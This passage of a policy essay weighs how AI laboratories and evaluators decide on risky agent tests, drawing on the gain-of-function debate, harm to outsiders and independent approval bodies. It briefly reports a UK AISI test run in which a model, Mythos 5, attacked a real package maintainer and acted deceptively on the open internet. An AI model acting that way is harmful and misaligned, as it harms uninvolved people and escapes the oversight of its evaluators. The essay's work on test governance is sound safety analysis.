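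A laboratory will find it hardest to use only solvable tasks at the limit of what models can do, where perhaps nobody has a solution. It can guarantee at least one solution by planting a flaw and recording how to exploit it, though such tasks may be tidier than real systems. It can reserve tasks that may have no solution for a small number of agents with no outside connection.

Few questions require every hazard at once, so these changes can also substitute for one another. For example, a study of how agents cooperate needs many agents and long runs, but not the real internet. A study of how an agent behaves on live websites might need the internet, but it could run one agent for an hour and have a person approve each message.

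When UK AISI replayed its most serious July run without internet access, Mythos 5 attacked again, which suggests that a simulation can preserve much of what a live run can teach. However, the researchers started the replay from a record of the live run. The result shows that a simulation can reproduce a known danger, but it is weaker evidence that an offline test would have revealed that danger first.

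### The gain-of-function precedent

Biologists have argued about a similar choice for more than a decade. To study a pathogen, gain-of-function researchers give it new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The results may help people prepare for natural outbreaks, but an accident could cause a new one. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for such work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it considered the risks and benefits, according to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016).

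The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from the company Gryphon Scientific, along with a separate ethical analysis. Gryphon's eight-month study is probably the most thorough attempt yet to weigh the dangers of experiments against what they teach. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015), the critic Lynn Klotz complained of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages.

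Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents much as an analyst would in LOPA. Casagrande (2016) told the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the team multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that an outbreak would escape local control and by the consequences of a global outbreak. Gryphon assessed benefits in words rather than numbers, by examining published arguments and interviewing researchers and other specialists. It judged, for example, that a type of study was "critical" for developing a vaccine or that other approaches could also provide the information.

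The team found very little data on how often people in biology laboratories make mistakes, so it could not rigorously estimate the absolute risk. It instead estimated relative risk by comparing modified pathogens with natural ones, which cancelled out much of the uncertainty, as comparing two designs does in LOPA. For one kind of modified seasonal flu, Casagrande estimated that an outbreak was two to three times as likely to escape control and might kill ten times as many people worldwide, so the risk was 20 to 30 times as high.

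Casagrande said that such figures could help people decide whether an experiment needed more safeguards, but not whether its benefits were worth the risk. An experiment could multiply a very small risk by 100 and still be safer than work on a natural strain. Casagrande thought much of the dispute came from disagreement about how much risk was acceptable.

The choice of benchmark also changed the estimated risk of the same experiments. In January 2016, Gryphon used the 1918 pandemic flu as its main comparison. By February, it had accounted for the protection people had gained from exposure to the 2009 flu, and a 1957 strain had become the riskiest natural one. An increase in how easily a virus spread no longer added much risk compared with that strain.

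After the assessment, the government moved to reviewing projects individually. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a framework for deciding whether to fund research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, one of the policies that NSABB (2023) later evaluated. Reviewers had to judge whether the benefits to society justified the risks, and whether researchers could answer the same question equally well with a safer method. The framework did not specify how much benefit would justify a given level of risk.

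Since 2025, US policy has moved towards prohibition. President Donald Trump ordered agencies to pause or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and a government-wide policy followed in July 2026. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 describes its main provisions in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The government will not fund seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily. An independent board, instead of the funding agencies, will review other projects that might qualify as dangerous. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

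The advantage of a ban is that nobody needs to weigh each project in the seven categories, but this makes the wording of the categories very important. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter regulation, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Of 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They remain on hold.

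AI laboratories have an advantage over Gryphon because they can often compare two versions of the same test. Most of the benefit is the same in both versions, so they need to value only the difference. They will still have Gryphon's problem when the choice is between a risky test and no test.

Casagrande recommended agreeing on the highest tolerable risk for each level of containment, regardless of the pathogen or the experiment. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the harm a run could do in each type of sandbox, regardless of the model. A laboratory should set these limits before it has a particular experiment to defend. It would still need to check whether a new model makes an existing sandbox less secure.

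### Harm to outsiders and the cost of refusing

Tests that Hugging Face and the maintainer targeted by Mythos 5 had never heard of exposed them to risk. Safety regulators treat such people differently from those who take part. HSE's upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. ICRP's dose limits do not apply to patients, who get the benefit of the scan as well as the radiation. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires operators of hazardous industrial sites to take people off-site into account. If a precaution transfers risk to somebody else, operators must subtract that risk from the precaution's benefits.

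The public as a whole benefits from the laboratory's test, because it may prevent the release of a dangerous model with weak safeguards. But the maintainer benefited no more than anyone else and faced much more of the danger. Consent would solve this if the target were fixed, and companies already give it when they pay testers to attack their systems. An agent on the open internet chooses its own target, so the laboratory doesn't know whom to ask.

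This also distorts the laboratory's calculation. In the earlier example, a company that counted only a tenth of the harm from an incident would value it at 100 instead of 1,000. Even with correct arithmetic, it would then accept an added chance of up to 3.6 percentage points, ten times the proper limit. A binding promise to compensate outsiders would make the company count some of the harm it had left out, though money can't repair every kind of harm.

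The people who run an experiment are also poorly placed to judge it because they want the result, yet they often supply the estimates of both its value and its risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, warns that commercial pressure and the pace of development may give well-intentioned developers blind spots.

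Handing tests to a public body doesn't remove this problem. UK AISI has no model to sell, yet it relied on an old judgement about internet access for its own evaluation. The approver should be independent of the team that wants the result, in a government institute as much as in a company. But a panel of outsiders alone may not know that a package server accepts uploads. A better arrangement would include the engineers who know the environment but give someone else the final decision.

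The strongest objection to this caution is that refusing a test also has a downside, because the danger remains unknown. Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that infectious disease experts make the same argument about pathogens, warning that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparedness for future outbreaks. For AI, the size of the downside depends on what the developer would do without the result. In the example, a cautious company that skipped the test would use strong safeguards and lose 10. A company in a hurry might release the model with weak safeguards, at an expected loss of 20. For that company, the open test is worth 18, more than twice as much as before.

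This is a good reason to run some test, but it does not make the open internet a better place to run it. The offline test would save the hurried company 14.4, so the open test is still worth only 3.6 more. Supporters of a risky test often compare it with having no information, when they should compare it with the best safer test.

The July incident also led to an important discovery, and other laboratories have learned from it. UK AISI wrote that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed, and that it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But UK AISI had not expected agents to direct their actions at real people, so it could not have weighed the discovery against the danger beforehand. A laboratory that had expected this behaviour could have studied it in a simulation first.

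### Who approves a risky run

The organisation that runs a test usually also approves it. The Australian guidance and the reforms at OpenAI and UK AISI improve internal control, but none gives outsiders a say in whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

Outside evaluators don't fill this gap. Hurel and colleagues list three functions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has identified for them: confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, testing its claims by independent methods, and adding to its capacity. The list does not include approving the developer's own experiments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that models can do harm before release through internal misuse, theft or their own autonomous actions. Internal auditors could examine whether a company follows its approval procedure, but the company would still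 have to decide who gives the approval.

Governments have limited power over this. UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In October 2026, the institute said that risks were emerging earlier, during development, and offered to help establish best practice, but did not seek to impose requirements on developers (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*).

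Biosafety committees at American research institutions are a more workable model for routine decisions than a national board. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would strengthen these committees while removing red tape for low-risk research. An AI laboratory could likewise let a research lead approve an offline study that uses a tested sandbox and a checklist. A committee with members from outside the project would decide on any study that connected an agent to real systems. It would record which decision the result would inform, why a safer test was not enough, who might be harmed and when the approval would expire.

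When an experiment could do harm far beyond the laboratory, even a good internal committee has a conflict of interest, because its employer receives most of the benefit and strangers bear much of the risk. There is a strong case for requiring approval from an outside body with legal authority. That body would need technical staff and a deadline, since a six-month review could push developers to release models untested.

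The burden would be heaviest for small evaluators. The earlier estimate for keeping reviews up to date was half of one person's time, which is 1% of staff capacity at an organisation of 50 people and 10% at one of five. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI summarised noted that evaluators have limited money, people and time and must choose what to measure. If reviews take too much time, small groups may leave the more dangerous tests to the developers, although outside evaluators were used to catch what developers miss.

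Shared tools would reduce the effort required. UK AISI has published a playbook that even a researcher running their first evaluation can use, with open-source code for some of its components. If an expert team did a HAZOP on a standard sandbox, small evaluators would need to review only what they changed. A hidden fault in that sandbox would affect everyone who used it, so its maintainers would need a way to warn all users at once and tell them to stop their runs.

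Developers could pay for the reviews or host the tests themselves. Hosting would spare an evaluator much of the security work, but the developer could then watch the test and control what the evaluator saw. Paying into a common fund that an independent body distributed would better protect the evaluator's independence. The developer would still have to explain the model's known behaviour, because no small evaluator could afford to rediscover it safely.
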